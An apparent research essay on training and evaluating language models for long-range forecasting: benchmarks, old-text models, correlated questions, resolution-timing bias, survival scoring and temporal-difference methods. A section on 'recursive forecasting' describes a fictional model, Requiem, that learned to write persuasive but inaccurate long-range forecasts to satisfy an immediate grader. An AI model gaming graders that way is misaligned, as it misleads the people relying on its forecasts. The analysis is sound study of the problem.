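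| Topic and horizon | Share of events that happened | Forecasters' Brier score (lower is better) | Brier score from always stating that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

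The forecasters' scores got worse at longer horizons, both because they knew less and because more things happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder. The base-rate score in the last column accounts for this added difficulty. It is a demanding standard, since nobody in 1997 could have known these frequencies. The forecasters still beat it at 25 years on both topics, but on borders their lead shrank from about a third of the base-rate score at five years to about an eighth at 25.

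The forecasters remained fairly well calibrated on long-range questions. At 25 years, their average forecast was 6 percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and 3 points too low for borders.

Skill at short range was also associated with skill at long range. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters at all three horizons. Specialists in border disputes had no clear advantage at any horizon, and errors on that topic grew with the horizon about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear proliferation. This is some of the best evidence for carry-over, but it is limited. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The "yes" answers on nuclear weapons all come from three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Forecasts also had to be in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of them were zero.

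The same forecasts show how a good short-range forecaster could fail at long range. If the risk of an event is 10% over five years and stays constant, it is 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that these forecasters stayed too close to their first number. They reject the explanation that the real risks changed over time, at least for 1997 to 2022. Training on five-year questions alone would not correct this error, because the five-year forecasts could be perfect.

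In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, some about the next few years and others about catastrophes by 2100. A newer study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. People's accuracy on these had almost no correlation with how high they put the risks by 2100, so it gives no reason to trust the optimists over the pessimists, or the reverse. It also doesn't show whether accuracy carries over, because the questions about 2100 have no answers yet. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, and the institute can then compare the same people's accuracy at two horizons.

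The individual forecasters in that tournament did not beat a simple program that extended current trends. But some trends sped up. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

### What ForecastBench can show so far

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) could eventually measure directly whether language models' skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. It generates many of its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices or the number of protests in Niger each month. For each of these questions, a model gives eight forecasts, for 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. Only the date changes between these forecasts, so the benchmark avoids most of the problem of comparing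 questions on different subjects, such as football and Switzerland.

The first ForecastBench forecasts date from mid-2024, so one-year results have been available only since mid-2025. The first three-year results will come in mid-2027 and the first ten-year results in 2034. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that most of the resolved questions were those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the dates clearly support its point. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, but its announcement does not break down the results by horizon.

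ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until these questions resolve, the benchmark scores forecasts on them against the crowd's latest forecast. A good score on a distant event therefore shows only that the model agrees with the crowd, which it can do by looking up the crowd's forecast.

### Models that have read only old text

Developers can score a model's ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years if the model was trained only on text from 2010 or earlier and the questions are about 2020. They could also use those scores as a training signal.

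Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 2010 does not remove its knowledge of later events. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this on several models. When the instructions set a historical date, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. It labelled nearly all its answers about events from before its cutoff as predictions, and 82% of those were right, compared with 39% for events after its cutoff.

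Genuinely old models avoid this problem but are weak. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested models with cutoffs from 2017 to 2023 on Metaculus questions. GPT-2 XL, from the 2017 group, got 67% of later yes-or-no questions right, while LLaMA-7B, with a 2022 cutoff, got 57% right on a smaller set. With models this weak, a poor forecast is little evidence of how predictable the future is.

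Researchers have therefore begun to train models on old text. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a series of models with yearly training cutoffs and up to 4 billion parameters, trained on as many as a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of dated web text. They come close to Gemma-3-4B and LLaMA-7B, ordinary models of similar size, in common-sense reasoning and language comprehension. He, Lv and colleagues built date-limited models that follow chat instructions in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025). They treat the accuracy of these models as a lower bound on what was predictable at the time, since a stronger model with the same cutoff might do better.

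Other models are trained on much older text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens from before 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They measured how improbable talkie found the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is an early measurement of how a model's ability to anticipate events declines over decades, but a description of a moon landing may be improbable to the model either because the event itself was or because the vocabulary is new. Testing calibration would require questions that the model answers with stated probabilities.

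These models have several limitations as a way of training long-range forecasters:

- **There is little old text, and much of it is in poor condition.** Printed pages have to be scanned. For the same amount of computing, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind the models of 2026.
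- **Later facts slip in.** A modern introduction to an old book is enough. Despite filtering, talkie has some knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers also used modern Claude models to teach it conversation, which brought in modern habits.
- **The world was different.** According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. What it learned from being wrong about the 1930s might not help anyone forecast the 2030s.
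- **Reading old text is not the same as reasoning well about it.** Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best at assigning high probability to good answers, but commercial models were much better at writing answers of their own. Forecast training relies on a model writing out its reasoning.

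These problems matter less when the cutoff is more recent, so a 2010 cutoff is more promising for ten-year questions than a 1930 one. Developers could also use a model with a 2010 cutoff to test carry-over directly, by training it on questions that resolved in early 2011 and checking whether its forecasts for 2020 improve. An improvement would be a good reason to use the same training on a current model. If they trained it on the 2020 outcomes instead, it would learn about the 2010s, and they would need another decade to test it.

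### Why a thousand questions may count as twenty

A developer could write thousands of questions about 2020 for a model with a 2010 cutoff, but one pandemic affected the answers to questions about air travel, unemployment, school attendance and elections. A model that failed to predict the pandemic would get many of these questions wrong for the same reason.

Suppose there are n questions, and the scores on any two have an average correlation of ρ. If each score has variance σ², the variance of the average score is

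σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

If the questions were independent, the variance of the average score would be σ²/n. Correlated questions give only as much information about the average as n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. For 1,000 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20 independent questions.

| Questions | Effective number at a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 |
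| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 19.96 |

Writing more questions about the same decade hardly helps, because the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average over 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of 0.008. With a correlation of ρ = 0.05 between scores, the standard error is 0.056, well above the improvement of about 0.02 that Turtel and colleagues achieved with their best rewards. Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise, because a surprise that worsens both models' scores partly cancels out. The precision then depends on how correlated the differences between their scores are across questions.

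The problem affects training as well as testing. Training on single outcomes introduces errors that cancel only if they are largely independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about 2025 that depend on who wins the 2024 US presidential election. A hundred such questions might all resolve Yes if one candidate wins and No otherwise. If each candidate has an even chance, forecasting 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. Treating one candidate's win as certain gives a perfect score of 0 half the time and the worst possible score, 1, the other half. This is worse on average, but if that candidate wins, training will reinforce the overconfident forecast a hundred times.

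One event can also reverse a comparison between forecasters. In 1997, nuclear proliferation experts gave lower probabilities of nuclear war than other forecasters did. No nuclear war occurred, and the experts' average Brier score on those questions was 0.01, compared with 0.06 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

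Asking about the same thing on several dates adds less information than the number of forecasts suggests. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes this point about ForecastBench, where eight forecasts can concern one share price. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) covers 150 forecasts of economic growth for only 50 quarters and concludes that samples of this size have little power to show whether remembering outcomes improves a model's forecasts. It recommends repeating such comparisons, leaving out each period in turn, to see whether one unusual year produced the result.

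Adding questions from different periods helps much more than adding questions from the same period. Paleka and colleagues recommend varying the forecast date as well as the resolution date, so that the same election or pandemic does not dominate every test. With the same correlation of 0.05 within each decade and none between decades, 200 questions from each of five decades would provide as much information as about 91 independent questions, compared with 20 for a thousand questions from a single decade. Real decades are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. Testing across five decades would also require models with five different training cutoffs, and the earliest model would have the least text to learn from.

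## How does waiting for answers bias the forecasts?

A developer could write long-range questions today and train a model on the answers as they come in, but Yes answers often arrive before No answers. The question about a Mars landing before 2037 can resolve Yes as soon as somebody lands, but it can't resolve No until 2037 begins. Questions about wars, bankruptcies and scientific breakthroughs usually work the same way, so the developer may see only Yes answers for years.

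The same asymmetry affects human forecasters. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that people who prefer earlier rewards have a reason to overstate the probability of events that can happen early, even under a strictly proper scoring rule.

### Why impatience raises the best forecast

Suppose a forecaster gets her reward as soon as the question resolves. She believes the event has probability p and reports r. Because a Yes would come sooner than a No, she cares w times as much about her score if the event happens. Under the Brier score, the penalty she expects is

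wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

This is smallest where its slope, 2(1 − p)r − 2wp(1 − r), is zero, which gives

r = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If w is 1, the best report is p, the forecaster's actual belief. If w is 1.5, a forecaster who believes 40% does best by reporting 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6), or 50%. A forecaster who values a reward about 8% less for each year of delay would have a w of about 1.5 if a Yes came five years before a No.

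Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule would not remove the bias. A forecaster who weights the two outcomes by wp and 1 − p has the same incentives as a patient forecaster who thinks the probability is wp / (wp + 1 − p), so under any strictly proper rule both do best by reporting that probability.

The direction of the bias depends on which answer can come early. Hoga and Lehmann imagine a best-of-three series in which Alice has won the first game against Bob. She can win the series in the second game but can lose it only in the third. An impatient forecaster is therefore likely to overstate Alice's chances, or understate Bob's if the question is about him. If both answers can come early, as when the question is whether a certain person will become a company's next chief executive, the bias could go either way.

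Some questions ask when an event will happen, and the forecast gives a probability for every possible date. Hoga and Lehmann study these questions with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions. For each date, the score squares the difference between the forecast probability that the event has happened by then and the truth, which is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. It then adds up these squares over all dates.

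Let F(t) be the forecaster's honest probability that the event happens by time t, and let T be the time when it happens, or the deadline if it hasn't happened by then. If a reward at time t is worth e^(−kt) to her, where k is her discount rate, her best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−kT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−kT)].

The fraction is the average value of a reward that comes by time t, divided by the average over all possible times. Earlier rewards are worth more, so the fraction is at least 1 and the forecaster never understates the chance that the event happens by time t. In effect, she multiplies the probability of each date by the value of a reward on that date, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the event is equally likely at any time in the next ten years, a discount rate of 10% a year raises her reported chance that it happens within five years from 50% to 62% and moves her median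 date from 5 years away to 3.8.

### What Metaculus forecasts show

Nobody can observe forecasters' honest beliefs, so Hoga and Lehmann compared two kinds of yes-or-no question on Metaculus. They classified 775 questions by hand as resolving on a fixed date, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. Another 798 could resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. Metaculus uses the log score and awards points soon after each question resolves, so if impatience matters, forecasts should be too high on the second kind but not on the first.

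Forecasts of 25% came true 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions, but only 17.1% of the time on questions that could resolve Yes early. This difference alone doesn't show that timing is responsible, because the questions covered different subjects. A quarter of the forecasts on fixed-date questions were about elections, compared with 3% of the others. Hoga and Lehmann therefore weighted the questions to balance 80 topic labels across the two groups. In case the two kinds of question attracted different people, they also compared each person's forecasts on one kind with their forecasts on the other, using 202 forecasters who had each made at least 80 forecasts on each kind.

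The gap hardly changed with these controls. The table shows the average forecasts implied by the straight lines that Hoga and Lehmann fitted to the data.

| How often the events happened | Forecast on fixed-date questions | Forecast on questions that could resolve Yes early |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |

The lines are less reliable near the top, where they give an impossible forecast of 100.4% for events that happen 90% of the time. But the gap is clear, and it was about the same when Hoga and Lehmann kept only each person's first forecast on each question, so it doesn't come from people failing to lower their forecasts as the deadline approaches. Miscalibration added about 0.011 to the Brier score on questions that could resolve Yes early, and 0.002 on fixed-date questions.

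It is less certain that impatience causes the gap. People might overestimate how likely things are to change, which would also inflate forecasts of wars and resignations. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the bias reverses on questions that could resolve No early, and they find it implausible that a cognitive bias would do this. On 197 such questions, forecasts were too low on average, though the pattern was less clear.

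That reply is only partly convincing. Someone who overestimates change would also give too low a probability that a leader *stays* in office. Questions about sport, which make up most of the 197, are better evidence against this explanation. A team can be knocked out of a tournament long before it could win, and neither result clearly counts as change. But these questions are a narrow set, and people may misjudge sport for other reasons.

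The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. Half the forecasts were made within 118 days of the answer, but even if every Yes came a full year before a No, a forecaster with a discount rate of 10% a year would raise a 70% forecast only to 72%. Impatience could explain the 79% only if forecasters were far more impatient for points than investors are for money.

Some forecasters may care little about points they would receive years later. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a highly ranked forecaster on a question about whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law. He wrote that a Yes would earn him a lot of points, while a No would probably take five years, and by then he wouldn't care about his score.

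Hoga and Lehmann expect the bias to grow with the horizon, but they can't test this with their data because most long-range questions on Metaculus have no answers yet. A model that learns to imitate human forecasts may learn the same overstatement, whatever its cause.

### A scoring formula can do the same

Even perfectly patient forecasters can face these incentives. Sempere and Lawsen examined a score that Good Judgment Open and other platforms used in 2021. The score averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the days a question was open, so each day counted for more if the question closed early.

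In one example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question resolves No after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, those weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. The early forecast therefore counts 26 times as much when the answer is Yes as when it is No. Multiplying the 10% chance of Yes by 26 gives 2.6, so the forecast with the best expected score is 2.6 / (2.6 + 0.9), or about 74%, even though the true chance is 10%.

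The remedy is to divide by the number of days the question was *meant* to be open. Each day then counts equally, whatever the answer. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem, and that the platform its professional superforecasters use had a proper rule.

### How a training set can favour early answers

The delay before a reward arrives doesn't affect a language model in training, but its developer may weight the questions as if it did by adding each one to the training set when it resolves. Suppose the developer writes 1,000 questions about whether unrelated events will happen within ten years. Each event has a 5% chance of happening in any year if it hasn't happened already, so about 40% will happen by the deadline.

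| Years since the questions were written | Share resolved | Yes answers among resolved questions | Yes answers if open questions count as No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 100% | 23% |
| 9 | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

After two years, about 98 questions have resolved, all of them Yes. A model trained on these earns the highest reward by forecasting 100%, although the calibrated forecast is 40%. Its short-range forecasts could stay accurate, so checking them would not reveal the bias.

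Writing new questions every year doesn't solve the problem. If the developer adds another 1,000 each year, after ten years the training set has about 2,380 Yes answers, from all ten batches, and 600 No answers, all from the oldest batch. Yes answers make up 80% of the total, twice what they should.

Counting the open questions as No leads to the opposite error. In the example, the model would learn to forecast 10% after two years. Online advertisers face this problem when they predict whether someone who clicks on an ad will buy the product, because some people buy days later. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls the unfinished cases "fake negatives", and *MTL-MHOL* (2026) notes that training on them makes a model underestimate sales.

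Backtests have the same selection problem. Paleka and colleagues compare it to a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be Yes, because a No couldn't be confirmed until 2040. A question's inclusion can also reveal that the answer is No. A backtest run in 2025 could include the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 only because she had already died. In two earlier datasets, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions gave away their answers this way.

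They recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Hoga and Lehmann followed the same rule and dropped 35 Metaculus questions. But *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test that accepts Polymarket questions if they closed after the forecast date and resolved by 16 September 2026. This rule admits a question with a December deadline if the event happened in August, but excludes a similar question that is still open. Experts made the final selection and may have removed questions that resolved early.

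The choice of forecast dates can also create a bias. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a test with five forecast dates for each market, spread between its opening and its actual resolution. The model is given only the planned closing date, which doesn't reveal whether the market will resolve early. But if a year-long market resolves Yes after a month, all five forecasts come from that month, whereas if it resolves No after a year, they are spread over the whole year. Forecasts from the first month therefore come disproportionately from markets that resolved early. A model trained on such data would learn to overestimate the chance that the event in a newly opened market will happen soon.

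### Waiting, reweighting and correcting

The simplest remedy is to score every question on a date fixed in advance. If a person lands on Mars in 2031, the forecasts on that question would still get no score until 2037. Hoga and Lehmann prefer this approach for most purposes, because a Yes and a No then count equally even for an impatient forecaster. The drawback is the delay, which a developer can shorten by asking about nearer dates. The training questions for *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) resolve within three to seven days, but such questions give no practice at long-range forecasting. Asking about several dates, as ForecastBench does for share prices and other regularly updated data, provides some early scores while the later ones are pending.

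Another option is to pay more for forecasts on questions that resolve later. For a forecaster with a discount rate of 10% a year, a reward paid in ten years would have to be about 2.6 times as large to be worth as much as one paid today. But discount rates differ between people, and an organiser rarely knows them. Paying nothing would remove the financial incentive to distort forecasts, but also the financial incentive to make good ones, and forecasters would still care about their reputations.

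The equivalent for a training set is to change how much each answer counts. In the example with a new batch every year, all ten batches could have produced a Yes in their first year, but only the oldest could have produced a No. A first-year Yes should therefore count one-tenth as much as a No, a second-year Yes one-ninth, and so on. With these weights, the best forecast is again 40%. But this works only once at least one batch is complete. After two years, for example, there are no No answers to weight.

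Advertisers can estimate such weights from earlier customers, because most delays are short. *MTL-MHOL* describes one way to do this using data from an earlier cutoff date. In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) points out that the delay is itself evidence, since a customer who hasn't bought anything after a week is less likely ever to buy. His guarantees for learning from delayed answers assume that the learner already knows the correct probability of a Yes for cases still open. He leaves open how to estimate that probability from incomplete data.

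Forecasts can also be corrected afterwards. If a forecaster reports r with a known weight w, her belief was r / [r + w(1 − r)], so a report of 50% with a weight of 1.5 means she believed 40%. But w is hard to know. The Metaculus forecasts imply a weight of about 1.2 for events that happened 30% of the time and 1.6 for events that happened 70% of the time. Hoga and Lehmann warn against applying their estimates to other settings, and forecasts made a few months ahead are a poor basis for correcting ten-year ones.

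Levy used market prices as the reward, which avoided selecting only resolved questions because open questions have prices too. But those prices may also reflect traders' impatience and the effect of interest rates on long-dated contracts.

### Scoring one year at a time

*Survival analysis*, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live and how long machines last, offers a way to learn from questions that are still open. The model forecasts the chance that the event happens in each year, given that it hasn't happened before. This chance is called the *hazard*. If the hazards are h₁, h₂ and so on, the probability that the event happens within n years is

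1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

Each year is then a separate yes-or-no question. Of the developer's 1,000 events, about 50 happen in the first year and 950 don't. In the second year, about 48 of the remaining events happen and 902 don't. Both years include Yes and No answers in the right proportions, and the best forecast for each is 5%. If the yearly chance stays at 5%, the ten-year forecast is 40%, as it should be.

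Even an impatient forecaster does best by giving an honest forecast for each year, provided she receives each year's score at the end of that year. Her reward for the 2030 forecast, for example, then arrives at the same time whether the answer is Yes or No. She may still put less effort into her forecasts for later years.

*From Detection To Anticipation* (2026) uses this method to predict stuttering within the next 1.5 seconds of speech. A neural network forecasts 15 hazards, one for each tenth of a second. If a recording ends early, the later intervals are left out of the training data instead of being counted as free of stuttering. The same approach could suit Mantic's forecasting system, which already produces a probability distribution over dates.

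A developer can also score the whole distribution at once. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) treat the forecast the same way as the incomplete observation. If an event happened two years after the forecast, the log score uses the probability the forecast gave to that date. If it hasn't happened after two years, the score uses the total probability the forecast gave to its happening later or never. Jonkers and colleagues also derive similar versions of the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score.

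These scores are proper only if, given the information available to the forecaster, the time at which observation stops is unrelated to when the event would happen. A fixed end date usually meets this condition. The condition fails if a developer stops following questions when the news goes quiet, because the questions that remain are more likely to resolve Yes. Any weights must also be independent of the forecast being scored. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores with weights calculated from the forecast sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

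Even a proper score can't provide information about years nobody has observed. Suppose the yearly chance of a Mars landing is 5% for two years and then rises to 15% as rockets improve. The chance of a landing within ten years is then about 75%, compared with 40% if the yearly chance stays at 5%. The yearly chance is the same in both cases for the first two years, so scores from those years can't favor one ten-year forecast over the other.

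## Can a model's later forecast stand in for the outcome?

If nobody has landed on Mars after two years, the question is still open, but a forecaster knows more than she did at the start. Her new forecast takes into account whether Starship has gained the capabilities it lacked in 2026. A developer could therefore use a model's 2028 forecast as the reference forecast for its 2026 one, and give the reward after two years instead of ten.

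Using the model's later forecasts in place of outcomes could help with the developer's 1,000 ten-year questions, where neither training on the resolved questions alone nor counting the open ones as No gave the right forecast. After two years, each of the 902 open events still has a 34% chance of happening in the remaining eight. If the model's later forecasts are 100% for the 98 events that have happened and 34% for the rest, they average 40%, which is the calibrated ten-year forecast. The 34% is hard to get right, though, because the developer can't yet check that forecast against outcomes either.

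### Learning from the next forecast

*Temporal-difference learning* trains each forecast on the one that follows it. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains it with a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual method waits until Saturday and then moves both forecasts toward what happened. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made.

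If pₜ is the forecast at time t and y is the outcome, the usual method adjusts the forecast in proportion to y − pₜ. The simplest temporal-difference method replaces the outcome with the next forecast, so it adjusts in proportion to pₜ₊₁ − pₜ. It uses the actual outcome only to adjust the last forecast before the outcome is known.

A later forecast can be a better training target than the actual outcome. In Sutton's example, long experience of a board game shows that one position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, moves from there to the bad one, and wins anyway. Training on the outcome would treat the unfamiliar position as a winning one, while training on the next forecast would give it a 10% chance of winning. The 10% estimate is better because the win was luck.

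Sutton tested the idea on a simulated marker that starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row. A program had to forecast, from each square, the chance that the marker would leave on the right. When the program trained repeatedly on the same ten walks, its forecasts were closest to the true probabilities if the target was the next forecast, and furthest from them if the target was the final outcome. When it saw each walk only once, a method between these two did best, because using only the next forecast passes information about the outcome back just one step at a time.

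Sutton also proves that, for a simple kind of forecaster, the method leads on average to the true probabilities. The proof assumes that every sequence ends in an outcome, and that the chances of moving from one situation to another are fixed and depend only on the current situation. The game violates the last assumption if the bad position always leads to a win when the player arrives from the unfamiliar one. The forecast for the bad position averages over all the ways of reaching it, so training on that forecast gives the unfamiliar position too low a value.

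### Why honest forecasts lead back to the event

Suppose a model reports r today, and its reward depends on how close r is to q, the forecast it will make next month. Its expected squared error is

E[(r − q)²] = Var(q) + (r − E[q])².

Var(q), the variance of next month's forecast, doesn't depend on today's report, so the best report is E[q], the average of the forecasts the model might make next month, weighted by probability. If the later forecast has a 10% chance of being 100% and a 90% chance of being 34%, the best report today is about 40%.

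The last forecast before the outcome scores best if it equals the event's probability at that time. The forecast before it is scored against that last forecast, so it scores best if it equals the expected value of that probability, which is the event's probability given the earlier evidence. The same reasoning applies to each earlier forecast. If every forecast in the chain is honest, today's forecast is therefore the event's probability, even though the developer only compares it with a later forecast.

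This result depends on the scoring rule. The log score also works if the developer counts a later forecast of 34% as 34% of a Yes and 66% of a No. But if the developer rewards the smallest absolute difference between today's forecast and the later one, the model does best by reporting 34% today, because the later forecast will probably be exactly 34%. A model might give the same wrong answer if it takes the question "What will you forecast in two years?" literally.

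The later forecast must also use all the evidence behind the earlier one. Suppose a model reads a document in June that supports a 90% forecast, but its September search misses the document and it forecasts 50%. If this happens regularly, training the June forecasts to match the September ones teaches the model to ignore such documents. Notes that carry over from one date to the next, like those in Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet, would reduce this problem.

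When these conditions hold, later forecasts are much less noisy than outcomes. In the example, the variance is 0.24 for the ten-year outcome and about 0.04 for the two-year forecast. A developer would therefore need about a sixth as many questions to estimate the right forecast with the same precision.

### Recursive forecasting

In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a version of this idea for language models in Arun's *Recursive forecasting*. The post is about a model that could make good long-range forecasts but doesn't. Arun calls such a model a *myopic fitness-seeker*, meaning that it behaves as if it cared only about doing well on measures applied soon after it answers.

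Arun illustrates the problem with a fictional model, Requiem, in August 2032. Its forecasts are excellent one or two weeks ahead and good a month ahead. When its developers ask about a presidential election in November, it gives a polished and persuasive answer that turns out to be a poor forecast, even on points that its short-range record suggests it could have predicted well. During training, the developers could check forecasts against outcomes only when the questions resolved within about a month. For more distant questions, another model immediately graded how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to produce impressive answers to questions more than a month out, where its training didn't reward accuracy as it did for nearer ones.

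Arun's remedy is to divide the three-month forecast into steps of about a month:

| Date | Question for the model | What the developer compares the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your 7 October forecast? | The answer on 7 September |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | The answer on 7 October |
| 7 October | Who will win the election? | The result on 7 November |

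Every answer now gets its reward within about a month, the range in which Requiem makes its best forecasts.

Recursive forecasting uses almost the same procedure as temporal-difference learning. But temporal-difference learning teaches a forecaster something it doesn't yet know, whereas recursive forecasting tries to bring out a skill the model already has, which researchers call *elicitation*. The developers would explain to the model how the scoring works and why an honest forecast is its best strategy. Arun hopes this would improve the answers even before any training. If Requiem didn't understand elections, the explanation would not help, and the developers would have to train it in the ordinary way.

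Immediate grading doesn't always lead to Requiem's problem. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes a 35-billion-parameter model whose reward came from another model, which graded its searches, evidence and reasoning without knowing the outcomes. With the better of two training algorithms, training on these grades improved its Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions and from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 ForecastBench questions. The grading was detailed and heavily penalized invented facts, which may be why it rewarded more than polish. But all of these questions had resolved by mid-September 2026, so the results don't show whether the method improves forecasts years ahead.

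### Objections to the chain

Requiem could also earn a reward by predicting its own future mistakes. If the September forecast is going to be 60% when the evidence supports 50%, the August forecast that earns the most reward is 60%. Arun replies that the September model would lose reward by making such a mistake, which creates an incentive to find and correct it. This works only if the September model is at least as good at spotting the mistake as the August model.

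The model must also believe the later comparison will happen. If it thinks the exercise is a test with no reward, it may go back to writing answers that look good. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to models. They may not need to reward every forecast, since a model that expects a reward only some of the time might behave almost as well. The method would not help with a model that tries to please its readers regardless of the reward.

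Developers could instead use backtests, which check forecasts against real outcomes right away, but only for horizons no longer than the time since the model's training cutoff. If the cutoff was a year ago, developers can't use a backtest to reward a three-year forecast.

Short-sightedness may be useful for safety, because a model without goals for the distant future is less likely to make long-term plans. A chain of short forecasts lets developers get long-range answers without giving the model longer-term goals. But developers could then train a second AI to do whatever makes those forecasts look best, and that AI might learn to plan far ahead. Arun warns against this use. The method also assumes that nobody tampers with the final measurement or reward, and that the forecasts don't change the event they predict.

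People who run forecasting sites have considered similar chains for human forecasters. In the discussion of *higher order forecasts*, an essay on forecasts about forecasts, one reader suggests a question about 2050 in which each year's forecasters predict the next year's forecast. Another replies that a busy market already works this way, because a trader who expects the price to rise next week will buy today. In a market with few traders, nobody has much reason to expect next year's forecast to be accurate, so a chain wouldn't help. A developer training a model has more control because she can reward every forecast in the chain.

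### How small errors add up

Suppose a model forecasts a three-year question every quarter, and a small upward bias makes each forecast one percentage point higher than the expected value of the next. The last forecast is then one point above the event's probability, the one before it is two points above, and the first of the twelve is 12 points above.

When each forecast is scored against the next quarter's forecast, a one-point bias per quarter is hard to detect, even though it adds up to 12 points over three years. The one-point bias adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error of each quarterly comparison, while the 12-point bias adds 0.0144 to the first forecast's Brier score. Suppose the event's probability starts at 50% and news arrives at an even rate. Each quarterly change in the forecast then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a developer would need about 830 independent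 questions to detect the one-point bias in a single quarter (at two standard errors). Detecting the 12-point bias by comparing the first forecast with the outcomes would take only about 70 questions, but the developer would have to wait three years.

Other errors don't accumulate. If the model knows too little about elections, its last forecast before the vote may be 10 points too high, and its earlier forecasts will be too high by the same amount. Comparing each forecast with the next then shows no error, so nobody can detect it until the outcome is known.

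Arun gives a formula for the kind of bias that accumulates. Suppose the model maximises its expected reward plus b × r, where r is its forecast, so it slightly favours high forecasts. With squared error, its best report is the expected next forecast plus b/2, so the bias grows linearly, by one percentage point per step if b is 0.02. With the log score, each step adds a bias of b × r(1 − r). For an unlikely event, this is nearly proportional to the forecast, so the bias grows exponentially.

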